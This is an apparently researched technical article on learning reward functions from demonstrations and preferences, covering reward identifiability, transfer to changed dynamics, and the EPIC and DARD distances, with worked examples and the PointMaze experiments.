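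A single reward function may also be the wrong thing to learn. A person judging a car's driving may care about both speed and safety, and may find two clips impossible to compare. Drago and colleagues allow "incomparable" as a fourth answer, beside a preference for either clip and a tie. Under their extension of the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited answers would determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers would not determine which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would fit the answers equally well. A policy optimised for the sum would still be correct, but someone who later wants to put more weight on safety may not know which part of the learned reward to increase.

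### What changes when the data are limited?

Real data sets are finite, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a data set of a given size contains. The three destinations show why this can matter more than identifiability. A demonstrator with a choice between all three picks each with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$:

| | picks A | picks B | picks C |
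|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.00003% |

Unlimited choices from either demonstrator would reveal all the differences in value. With $\beta = 1$, a hundred choices will typically include about 26 of B and three or four of C, which is enough to put them in the right order. With $\beta = 5$, C appears about once in 3.3 million choices, and there is a 51% chance that a hundred choices will all be A. An algorithm that has seen only A has no basis for ranking B against C. A labeller with the same $\beta$, asked once to compare B and C, gives the right order 99.995% of the time.

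The mistake causes no regret until A closes. A robot that has learned the order A, C, B then goes to C, with a regret of 2.

Comparisons have this advantage because the researcher chooses the question. When a demonstrator picks B or C, the odds between those two are the same as when a labeller is asked to compare them, so the researcher learns as much about their order. But the demonstrator picks B or C in 29% of choices when $\beta = 1$, and in only one in 149 when $\beta = 5$. If A were closed, each demonstration would be as informative about that order as a labeller's answer. Similarly, a researcher who only asks labellers to compare A with another option will learn little about the order of B and C. With $\beta = 5$, the researcher would have to detect the difference between how often a labeller wrongly picks B over A, about once in 149 answers, and how often they wrongly pick C over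 A, about once in 3.3 million.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes both problems, shortage of data and lack of identifiability, with a single quantity called the curvature. It measures how strongly a demonstrator's policy responds to a small change in the reward in a given direction. A few demonstrations suffice where the curvature is large, but no number is enough where it is zero, as it is for shaping. For the value of C to the demonstrator with $\beta = 5$, the curvature is just above zero, so the value is identifiable in principle, but hardly anyone could collect enough demonstrations to identify it.

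Lazzati and Metelli raise a related objection, that the original framework labels an ambiguity as harmful or harmless without measuring the harm, although a small loss may be acceptable. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest, and using that loss to measure how uninformative the data are. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 3, an optimal demonstrator has always picked A, and A has now closed. Choosing either B or C could lose 3, but tossing a coin between them limits the worst expected loss to 1.5. One error-free answer that B beats C would reduce that loss to zero.

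### When does the ambiguity do harm?

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues found that unlimited runs from any of the three demonstrators are enough to compute an optimal policy there, as are unlimited noisy comparisons of clips or of whole runs. Runs from an optimal demonstrator are among the most ambiguous sources they studied, but a robot can still learn from them to go round the flowerbed. Error-free comparisons of clips are not always enough, because in some random environments the order of the rewards does not determine which policy is best. These results assume that the algorithm has the right behavioural model.

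The picture changes once the dynamics do, because S'-redistribution can then give an affected action any expected reward. The proof takes one line of algebra for each state and action. Let the vector $p$ contain the old probabilities of the next states and the vector $q$ the new ones. The altered rewards $r$ have to satisfy

$$p \cdot r = \text{the old expected reward}, \qquad q \cdot r = \text{any number at all}.$$

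Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so these equations always have a solution. No demonstrator's behavior can distinguish reward functions that differ only by S'-redistribution, so even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment place no limit on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

Skalse and Abate express this as a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two rank policies in opposite orders. Whatever the demonstrations show, the feasible set contains pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. A slight change in the outcomes of one action in one state is enough to cause this. The same holds if only the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

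This theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons, because they determine the rewards of individual outcomes. They still leave shaping undetermined, but shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the discount factor stays the same. They also leave undetermined the rewards of transitions that could not occur when the researcher collected the data. If the new environment makes such transitions common, no source of data helps, and the learned reward there depends mainly on how the learning algorithm generalizes.

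The theorem also needs rewards that can depend on the next state, since S'-redistribution is otherwise impossible. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and the action, shaping is still possible, but in the averaged form given by the economists' formula, which depends on the dynamics through the expectation. Suppose the gardener sets a penalty of 1 for setting out on the slippery path, whatever happens next, and 5 for choosing to cross the flowerbed. The robot slides off the path 20% of the time. If the flowerbed has a potential of −50 and every other state has a potential of 0, the penalty for setting out becomes 10, the penalty for crossing becomes 50, and the reward for leaving the flowerbed for the dock rises from 10 to 60. Taking the path is still worth 7.28 and crossing is still worth 4, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the path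 dries a little and the chance of sliding falls to 10%, taking the path is really worth 7.19, but only 2.69 under the learned reward, which is less than the 4 for crossing. The robot therefore crosses the flowerbed, with a regret of 3.19.

This error is limited in a way that errors from S'-redistribution are not. It equals the discount factor times the change in the probability of sliding times the potential, or 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5. If the chance of sliding fell only to 19%, the error would be 0.45 and the robot would stay on the path. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) proved more generally that, for MCE-type demonstrators and rewards that depend on states and actions, a reward learned in one environment causes little loss in another with sufficiently similar dynamics. Their bound grows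 with the square of an angle-based measure of the difference between the dynamics, and with the square of the range of reward functions considered. Restricting an algorithm to modest rewards therefore gives some protection that the worst-case theorems don't account for.

The protection fails when the environments differ a lot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a two-state environment in which the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In that environment, an agent rewarded for being in the second state behaves exactly like one penalized for it. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, a policy trained on the penalty keeps leaving it, even if the true reward favours staying. Villin and colleagues state the general rule in terms of directions in the space of reward functions. Demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only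 in the directions that affect behaviour there, and the learned reward transfers only to environments where much the same directions affect behaviour.

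## How does EPIC measure the distance between two reward functions?

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy collects. They can't tell whether a poor result comes from a wrong reward or from a training algorithm that failed to optimise it, and a good result may hold only in the environment where they ran the test. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare two reward functions without training a policy. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form without potential shaping, then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate.

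### Removing the shaping

In an example world with two states, x and y, the agent can always stay or move, and the discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in y and 0 for every step that ends in x, so the transitions xx, xy, yx and yy have rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Shaping with a potential of 0 for x and 4 for y changes these rewards to 0, 3, −4 and −1. The best behaviour is still to go to y and stay there.

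The standard form, called the canonical form, is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random draws from one distribution over states, and $A$ is a random action. The formula is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ by a random action to a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. Then

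$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

Shaping with a potential $\Phi$, whose average is $\bar\Phi$, changes each of the four terms:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $-m(s)$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| $\gamma\, m(s')$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\gamma\,\bar m$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

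The changes add up to zero. Subtracting $m(s)$ cancels the potential of the state the agent leaves, and adding $\gamma\,m(s')$ cancels the potential of the state it enters. The last term cancels the remaining constants. This works only because $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution, and therefore the same average potential.

In the two-state example, with x and y equally likely, the shaped reward averages 1.5 on leaving x, −2.5 on leaving y and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from x to y is therefore 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The true reward averages 0.5 on leaving either state, which gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the same move. The other three transitions agree too:

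| | xx | xy | yx | yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Canonical form of both | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for staying put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its canonical form | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The canonical form is the shaped version of the original reward in which the average reward for leaving each state is zero.

### From correlation to distance

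Two canonical forms may still differ in scale. EPIC removes this difference by using the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which doesn't change when somebody multiplies either set of numbers by a positive constant. The Pearson distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The Pearson distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 1 when the correlation is −1. The raw true and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and a Pearson distance of 0.447, even though the two reward functions are equivalent. Their EPIC distance is 0 because EPIC compares their canonical forms, which are identical.

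The reward for staying put has a correlation of 0 with the true reward, so their distance is 0.707. Both reward functions favour staying in y, but they favour different actions in x. A reward for arriving at x instead of y would be at a distance of 1 from the true reward.

Because of the square root, a small distance can correspond to an even smaller loss of correlation. The correlation is 0.98 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.82 at a distance of 0.3. It is negative at any distance above 0.707.

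The square root also makes the measure obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues point out that this helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A researcher can build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and within, say, 0.05 of the true reward, then compare many learned rewards with it. Each result will be within 0.05 of the learned reward's distance from the true reward.

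### Which transitions count?

The correlation depends on the coverage distribution, which is the weighted set of transitions on which EPIC compares the two canonical forms. So far, all four transitions have had equal weight. If moves out of y get 90% of the weight and moves out of x get 10%, with the canonical forms unchanged, the distance between the true reward and the reward for staying put falls from 0.707 to 0.316. If only moves out of y count, the distance falls to 0, even though an agent that starts in x and optimises the reward for staying put will never reach y.

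The coverage distribution should therefore include the places a policy trained on the learned reward might go, which may be far from any route a demonstrator would take. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward function called Mirage for a maze in which the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert's runs, because the expert never goes near the spot, and 0.017 on transitions from random actions. A policy that switched at random between expert and random actions often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal, and the distance on its transitions was 0.397.

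Including impossible transitions can make EPIC distances misleading. Gleave and colleagues drew the start and end of each transition independently at random, so that the agent in effect teleported. This hid a serious error in Mirage, which was only 0.00006 from the true reward. It also exaggerated the error in a neural network trained to reproduce the true reward, whose distance rose from 0.036 on random actions to 0.398, probably because the network had never seen such jumps in training. The team therefore recommends broad coverage of plausible transitions.

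The distributions used for the averages in the canonical form should be broad too, to limit the effect of an error in a single reward. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by 100 on one transition, and the discount factor is 0.99. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, a formula in the paper shows that the error changes the correction applied to any transition by at most 0.25. With only two equally likely states and the same four actions, it could change a correction by 18.7.

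### Two simpler distances

No established method existed for comparing reward functions directly, so Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines to compare with EPIC. Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions give to the same set of complete runs. It is easy to compute, but shaping changes a run's return by an amount that depends on where the run starts. If the starting state varies, shaping with large enough potentials can push the ERC distance between any two reward functions close to 0 or 1.

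Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) uses the ordinary numerical distance but allows for shaping and scale. It searches the reward functions equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second. It then divides that distance by the distance found by the same search when a reward of zero everywhere replaces the first function. A computer can do this search exactly in a small grid, but in larger environments it has to adjust a scale, a constant and a neural network for the potential step by step, and it may stop before finding the closest match.

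The team compared the three distances on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. One reward function gives 1 for being very near the centre, and another is a shaped version of it. Each comes with or without a penalty for hard acceleration. The table shows one equivalent pair, and one pair that differs in the acceleration penalty:

| | Equivalent pair | Different penalty |
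|---|---|---|
| EPIC | below 0.001 | 0.51 |
| ERC | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| NPEC | 0.22 or 0.58 | 0.81 or 0.84 |

ERC ranks the two pairs in the wrong order because the agent's starting position varies. NPEC ranks them correctly, but it gives the equivalent pair a nonzero distance when the distance should be 0. Its result also depends on which reward function comes first, which is why there are two figures. NPEC does much better on the other equivalent pair, with a distance of 0.04. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, some NPEC distances exceed 1, the highest value the definition allows.

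ERC did better than EPIC on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the reward functions all had similar shaping. The EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflipping reward was about 0.71, even when both were for the same direction. ERC distances were smaller for those same-direction pairs, which reflects a real similarity. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in some circumstances but advise against relying on it alone.

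### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small grid a computer can calculate EPIC exactly. In larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution, for example by recording an agent that acts at random.
2. Draw a second batch of states and actions to use in the averages. The team took the states and actions from the coverage distribution too, but sampled them independently.
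3. For each transition in the first batch, compute the canonical reward under both reward functions, replacing each expectation with an average over the second batch. The last term, $\gamma\,\bar m$, is the same for every transition and can't affect the correlation, so the program skips it.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of canonical rewards and convert it to a distance.

The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes, but evaluating a reward function takes much less compute than training a policy. The team timed 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass. With 4,096 samples in each batch and three repetitions, EPIC took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. With 32,768 samples in each batch and 30 repetitions, EPIC was more precise and took just under two hours. Training three policies on each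 of the five reward functions would have taken about four hours. NPEC took over eight hours according to the paper's table of running times, but 31 hours according to its main text.

The procedure assumes that the program can evaluate both reward functions on any transition. This is true of a neural network but not of a data set that contains rewards only for recorded transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested the effect of missing transitions. They gave every transition among eight states a reward of 1, applied random shaping 1,000 times, and calculated one canonical reward each time. The result should have been the same every time, and it was when every transition was available. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing. The averages are wrong because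 the formula still divides by the full number of transitions, as if each missing reward were 0.

### Path and Cliff

Comparing reward functions by training policies on them can miss differences that EPIC detects. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same optimal policy, which goes along the middle row. A policy trained on either one would therefore have no regret under the other, even though their EPIC distance is 0.27.

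The difference affects behaviour once the floor is slippery. Under Cliff, an agent on the middle row could slip into a square with a penalty of 4, so the best policy takes the top row instead, for a penalty of 1. Under Path, the optimal policy is different. EPIC found the difference between the reward functions even though the coverage distribution contained only moves on the dry floor, because it compares the rewards for all the moves available in each square, including those that neither optimal policy would make.

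EPIC's canonical form has to cover changes like this without knowing which ones will occur, so it averages over transitions between every pair of states, including impossible ones, even if the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward could assign almost any number to that event, because nothing like it appeared in training. They took a reward function equivalent to the true one and replaced its values with random noise on impossible transitions only. In a simulated task of steering between bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this altered reward and the true reward was 0.64, yet policies trained on the altered reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true one.

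## What happened when both methods were tested on the same task?

Gleave and colleagues compared the two methods in the paper that introduced EPIC. They learned rewards for a simulated maze from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and from preferences. They then measured each reward's distance from the true one and trained new policies on it. Policies trained on the preference-based reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, but policies trained on the IRL rewards failed.

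### The maze and the four learners

The maze, called PointMaze, has a wall between the agent and the goal. The team built the misleading reward function Mirage for this maze. A test version has the wall in a different place, so a policy trained in the original maze runs into the wall. A correct reward function should work in both mazes.

The team compared four learners with reward networks of the same size. Regression fitted the network to the true reward of each transition. This would be impossible for what a real person wants, but it shows how well such a network can do with the best possible labels. The preference-based learner used Christiano and colleagues' method, with a synthetic labeller that compared five-step clips.

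The other two learners used adversarial IRL, which trains a policy alongside the reward. A classifier learns to distinguish the policy's transitions from an expert's, and the algorithm derives the reward from the classifier. The policy trains on that reward, so its behaviour approaches the expert's. In the state-only version, the reward can depend only on where the agent is and how it is moving, while the state-action version lets it depend on the action too.

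The team tested each reward by retraining, which means freezing the reward and training nine policies on it from scratch in each maze. The table shows the policies' average true returns, which are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The EPIC distances use transitions from an agent that acted at random in the training maze. The last row shows Mirage for comparison.

| Reward function | EPIC distance × 1,000 | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
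|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| IRL, state-only | 572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, state-action | 776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

### How large was the gap?

In the training maze, the returns from the preference-based reward (95% confidence interval −5.90 to −5.26) and the true reward (−6.04 to −4.46) differ by less than the margin of error. In the test maze, the preference-based reward produced better policies than the true reward did, and the intervals don't overlap. No policy can beat the optimal one on the true reward, so reinforcement learning must have fallen short of the optimum when it trained on the true reward in that maze. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence of a reward function's quality. The returns from the IRL rewards, however, are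 at least 16 points below those from the true reward in both mazes.

The EPIC distances are easier to interpret as correlations. After EPIC removes shaping, the preference-based reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, and the state-only IRL reward has a correlation of 0.35. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives about 0.7 as the EPIC distance between unrelated rewards. The state-action IRL reward is further than that from the true reward, at 0.776. This corresponds to a correlation of −0.20, so the learned reward tends to be high where the true reward is low.

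This gap doesn't depend on using random behaviour for the coverage distribution. On an expert's transitions, the distance is 0.100 for the preference-based reward, 0.520 for the state-only IRL reward and 0.930 for the state-action IRL reward. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distances are 0.057, 0.404 and 0.894, respectively.

Yet the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze. Their returns were −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the state-action reward, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. Someone who looked only at these policies would have concluded that IRL had succeeded. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions these policies make, but not on the different transitions a policy makes when it starts training from scratch.

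Mirage shows how a distance can mislead in the same way. Measured on random behaviour, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward, including the one from regression, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as policies trained on the state-action IRL reward. The problem shows up on the mixture of expert and random behaviour, where Mirage is about as far from the true reward as the state-only IRL reward.

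Testing on a narrow set of transitions can also make a good reward look bad. The team confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal and used its transitions to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true reward. The distance was 0.705 for the regression reward and 0.558 for the state-action IRL reward, although only the regression reward is useful for training a policy.

### Was the data or the algorithm at fault?

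The table compares two complete systems, which differed in much more than the kind of data they used. Gleave and colleagues say their goal was to evaluate distance measures, not reward learning algorithms.

One difference between the methods was their training data. The IRL learners had 100,000 steps of demonstrations, all from the best of nine policies trained on the true reward. Such an expert goes to the goal, so its demonstrations seldom show what happens elsewhere. The preference-based learner drew a fresh batch of clips each time from the coverage distribution, which the team also used to compute the EPIC distance. The EPIC distance therefore tested the preference-based reward on the kind of transitions it had learned from, but tested the IRL rewards partly on places the expert never went.

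The amounts of data differed too. The preference-based learner trained on five million steps of clips, which is about 500,000 answers at five steps per clip and two clips per comparison, and every answer was correct. With a realistic number of human answers, such as the 700 per task that Christiano and colleagues used, the preference-based reward might have been much worse.

The team also tuned the preference-based learner more carefully, trying a range of batch sizes, clip lengths and learning rates. For adversarial IRL, they trained for longer but otherwise kept the default settings. They did favour IRL in one way: because its results varied so much, they trained each version five times and kept the run with the highest true return. IRL still did worse than the other methods.

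The first version of the paper, from June 2020, shows how much the IRL results depend on such choices. There, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial IRL for about a tenth as many steps and used somewhat different settings for reinforcement learning. The preference-based reward worked in both mazes, as it did later, but the IRL rewards behaved quite differently:

| IRL reward | Training maze, first version | Training maze, final version | Test maze, first version | Test maze, final version |
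|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only | −28.5 | −27.3 | −11.7 | −22.7 |
| State-action | −6.91 | −30.7 | −28.5 | −29.0 |

In the first version, retraining on the state-action reward nearly matched the −5.99 achieved with the true reward in the training maze and failed only when the wall moved. Ten times as much IRL training did not help, and the final rewards were further from the true one on random behaviour than the first ones were. No IRL reward worked in both mazes in either version. The failure is therefore more than a fluke of one run, but both versions used the same algorithm and the same kind of demonstrations, so we can't tell from them which was responsible.

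### What would isolate the data source?

Two more experiments in the same maze would help separate the causes. In the first, the preference-based learner would see only clips from the expert's routes. If its reward also failed, narrow coverage would be the likely cause. In the second, the IRL learner would get demonstrations that start all over the maze, including behind the wall and in the far corners. If its reward still failed, the algorithm would be the most likely cause. Running several other IRL algorithms on the same demonstrations would then show whether the problem was specific to the adversarial one.

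A fair comparison would also give both methods the same labelling budget. This is probably best measured in minutes of a person's time, because 100 steps of demonstration and 100 preference judgements take different amounts of work and contain different amounts of information. The researchers would also have to tune both methods equally and report every run, not just the best one.

### Later comparisons

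No later study meets all these conditions, but two come closer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of synthetic feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. Each kind had 10,000 items, and all were used to train the same type of reward network. To produce demonstrations, the team took clips from policies at many stages of training, returned the simulator to the state where each clip began, and let expert policies continue from there, so the demonstrations and the comparisons had roughly the same coverage.

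The team also used the same learning rule for demonstrations and preferences. They turned each demonstration into a comparison in which an expert's clip is preferred to a random policy's clip, then fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry model. This avoids adversarial IRL, but it also means the study tests demonstrations as data rather than IRL as a method.

Under these conditions, comparisons had no general advantage. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat them across the environments, and demonstrations did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The most consistently successful kind of feedback gave the average true reward for groups of similar situations, which is close to the data used for regression in PointMaze.

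Rewards learned from demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than most of the others, but policies trained on them still came close to expert performance in Humanoid, a task with a simulated two-legged robot. Metz and colleagues conclude that a reward can be useful for training without resembling the true one. Shaping may partly explain the low correlations, because they compared the rewards directly, and shaping can lower the correlation between two rewards without changing the best behaviour. They also trained and tested in the same environments, so they did not test a change like the moved wall.

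Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested rewards in new environments and found that whether demonstrations or comparisons work better depends on how much data there is. They measured how much of the space of possible rewards remained feasible after a given number of error-free queries. In a small grid with two features, five demonstrations left a smaller feasible set than five comparisons did, but with unlimited data, comparisons left the smaller set.

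The garden robot example shows why. Suppose the robot can go round the flowerbed, cross it, or wait at the gate. From one demonstration of going round, the learner can infer that this is at least as good as crossing and at least as good as waiting. It would need two comparisons to learn the same, because each covers only one pair. But a third comparison can establish whether crossing is better than waiting, which no number of demonstrations from an optimal gardener would reveal. Larian and colleagues prove that, given unlimited error-free data from one environment, comparisons always leave a smaller feasible set than demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations leave at least one such ordering undetermined. The PointMaze experiment, with about 500,000 answers, was much closer to the unlimited case than to the five-query one.

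They then gave each kind of feedback the same query budget and the same learner, an IRL algorithm that looks for the reward with the widest margin, and measured regret in layouts the learner had never seen. When they picked queries at random, demonstrations did comparatively well. Comparisons did poorly in a grid with lava, even worse than having a person press an emergency stop, because two random runs seldom differ in whether they touch lava. When a teacher who knew the true reward picked the most informative layouts and queries, regret was zero or nearly zero for every kind of feedback. This teacher needed an average of about five layouts to convey all the available information through demonstrations and about seven through comparisons.

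In these tests, the choice of questions and environments mattered more than the kind of feedback. But the tests were much easier than PointMaze in one respect. In the lava grid, for example, the learner was given the form of the reward, a weighted sum of four known features, and had to find only the weights, whereas the IRL learners in PointMaze had to train a whole neural network.

Another study suggests that this makes a large difference. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods in sequence. They learned from comparisons how well each action serves a particular value, such as professionalism, and then used IRL only to estimate the weight an agent gives each value. For simulated firefighters with two values, IRL recovered the weights to within 0.002. The resulting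 reward correctly predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between randomly chosen runs, many of them far from optimal. The algorithm learned from the firefighters' complete policies, which provide more information than a set of recordings would.

The same method recovered the weights less exactly on a road network based on Shanghai's, where simulated drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver's true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but IRL found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The learned reward still led to equally good routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads with low fuel consumption also tend to be fast, so different weights can account for the same journeys. Another reason is probably that these drivers always took the best route, while the firefighters sometimes made mistakes, which reveal how the other options compare.

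All these demonstrations came from competent programs, and people often perform worse. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when a person acts very suboptimally, even if the person is equally error-prone at both. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues observed that IRL often works poorly in robotics because good demonstrations are hard to get, while preference-based learning needs many questions because each answer contains little information. They proposed using demonstrations to get a rough idea of the reward, then refining it with comparisons.

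*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) later tested this approach and found that even a few poor demonstrations can hinder learning. With Fetch, a simulated robot for which good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting from one demonstration worked better than starting from none, but starting from three worked less well than starting from one. The extra demonstrations made the algorithm more confident in a reward that was further from the true one, and it then had to use the comparisons to correct the error.

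## Does a small distance mean low regret?

A distance between reward functions is useful only if it predicts what happens when a policy optimises the learned one. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for some distances, but the learned reward can still contain a serious error when the distance is small, or be harmless when it is large.

### Testing a reward by training a policy

The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it under the true reward, without computing a distance between the two. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and warn that it can produce false negatives and false positives.

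In a false negative, the reward is right but the training fails. Wulfe and colleagues found a case in Bouncing Balls, their simulated task of steering between moving balls to a goal. They trained policies on six reward functions, including the true one, and the policy trained on the true reward did worst. Its average true return was 9.6, compared with 12.0 for a policy trained on a shaped version of the same reward. Both versions have the same optimal policies, so the difference must come from the training. The shaped version was probably easier to learn from because it also rewards progress towards the goal, while the true one gives reward only near the goal.

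In a false positive, the reward is wrong but the policy does well because nothing in the test exposes the error. The garden robot with the exaggerated penalty for the flowerbed passes every test in which the path is open. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers who keep adjusting a reward until the trained policy behaves well can end up with a reward that suits only a particular training algorithm or environment.

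The rollout method is also slow, and running a policy trained on an unchecked reward can be dangerous in driving or medicine. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that one kind of test is often not enough, and they describe three that researchers combine: training policies, measuring distances, and converting rewards into a form people can inspect.

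### How strong is EPIC's guarantee?

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough EPIC distance limits regret. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, with optimal policies $\pi_\star$ and $\hat\pi$. Then

$$J(\pi_\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The left side is the regret. On the right, $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true rewards, calculated from their squares. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight of all the steps in an endless run. $K$ describes how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions the two policies make. It must be large enough that $K$ times any transition's weight in the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of the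 policies makes, no $K$ is large enough and the guarantee does not apply, as with Mirage on an expert's transitions.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee is very loose. Suppose every true reward is either 1 or −1. The norm is then at least 1 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so the right side is at least $1{,}600 \times K \times D$. But returns in this task lie between −100 and 100, so the regret can't exceed 200. The guarantee therefore can't improve on that limit unless $K \times D$ is below 0.125.

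| Coverage | $K$ | Distance needed for the guarantee to add anything |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 1 | below 0.125 |
| Uniform, 5 states and 2 actions | 50 | below 0.0025 |
| Uniform, 100 states and 4 actions | 40,000 | below 0.0000031 |

The values of $K$ for uniform coverage are for the worst case, where a policy is certain to make a particular transition at some step. This happens when a deterministic policy starts from a fixed state in a predictable environment. The preference-based reward in PointMaze has a distance of about 0.069, and even with $K = 1$, a distance of 0.069 would allow a regret of 110, more than half the maximum.

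Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution lowers $K$, but makes the distribution more likely to miss transitions that become possible later.

The theorem's main value is qualitative. It shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, under any dynamics, as long as the coverage is adequate. The rollout method gives no such guarantee for environments in which it hasn't been run. EPIC can also be much more informative in practice than the theorem suggests. Gleave and colleagues measured the learned PointMaze rewards at intervals during learning and found that their distance from the true reward closely tracked the regret of policies trained on them.

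### Why can a large distance be harmless?

A small EPIC distance limits the regret, but a large one doesn't imply that there will be any. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could imply regret in every environment. Suppose an agent moves to a random state at every step, whatever action it takes, and its reward depends only on where it arrives. All policies then have the same expected return, so the regret is zero for every learned reward, including the negative of the true reward.

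EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so with the same coverage it gives the same distance in this environment as in one where the agent controls its movements. To guarantee that a large distance matters, a measure has to account for what actions can achieve. Two later measures, DARD and STARC, do this in different ways.

### DARD and impossible transitions

Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to fix EPIC's dependence on impossible transitions. They replaced EPIC's canonical form with

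$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$A$ is still a random action, but $S'$ is now a state the agent can reach from $s$ with that action, and $S''$ is one it can reach from $s'$. A simulator or a learned model of the dynamics supplies both. DARD then computes the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards, as EPIC does.

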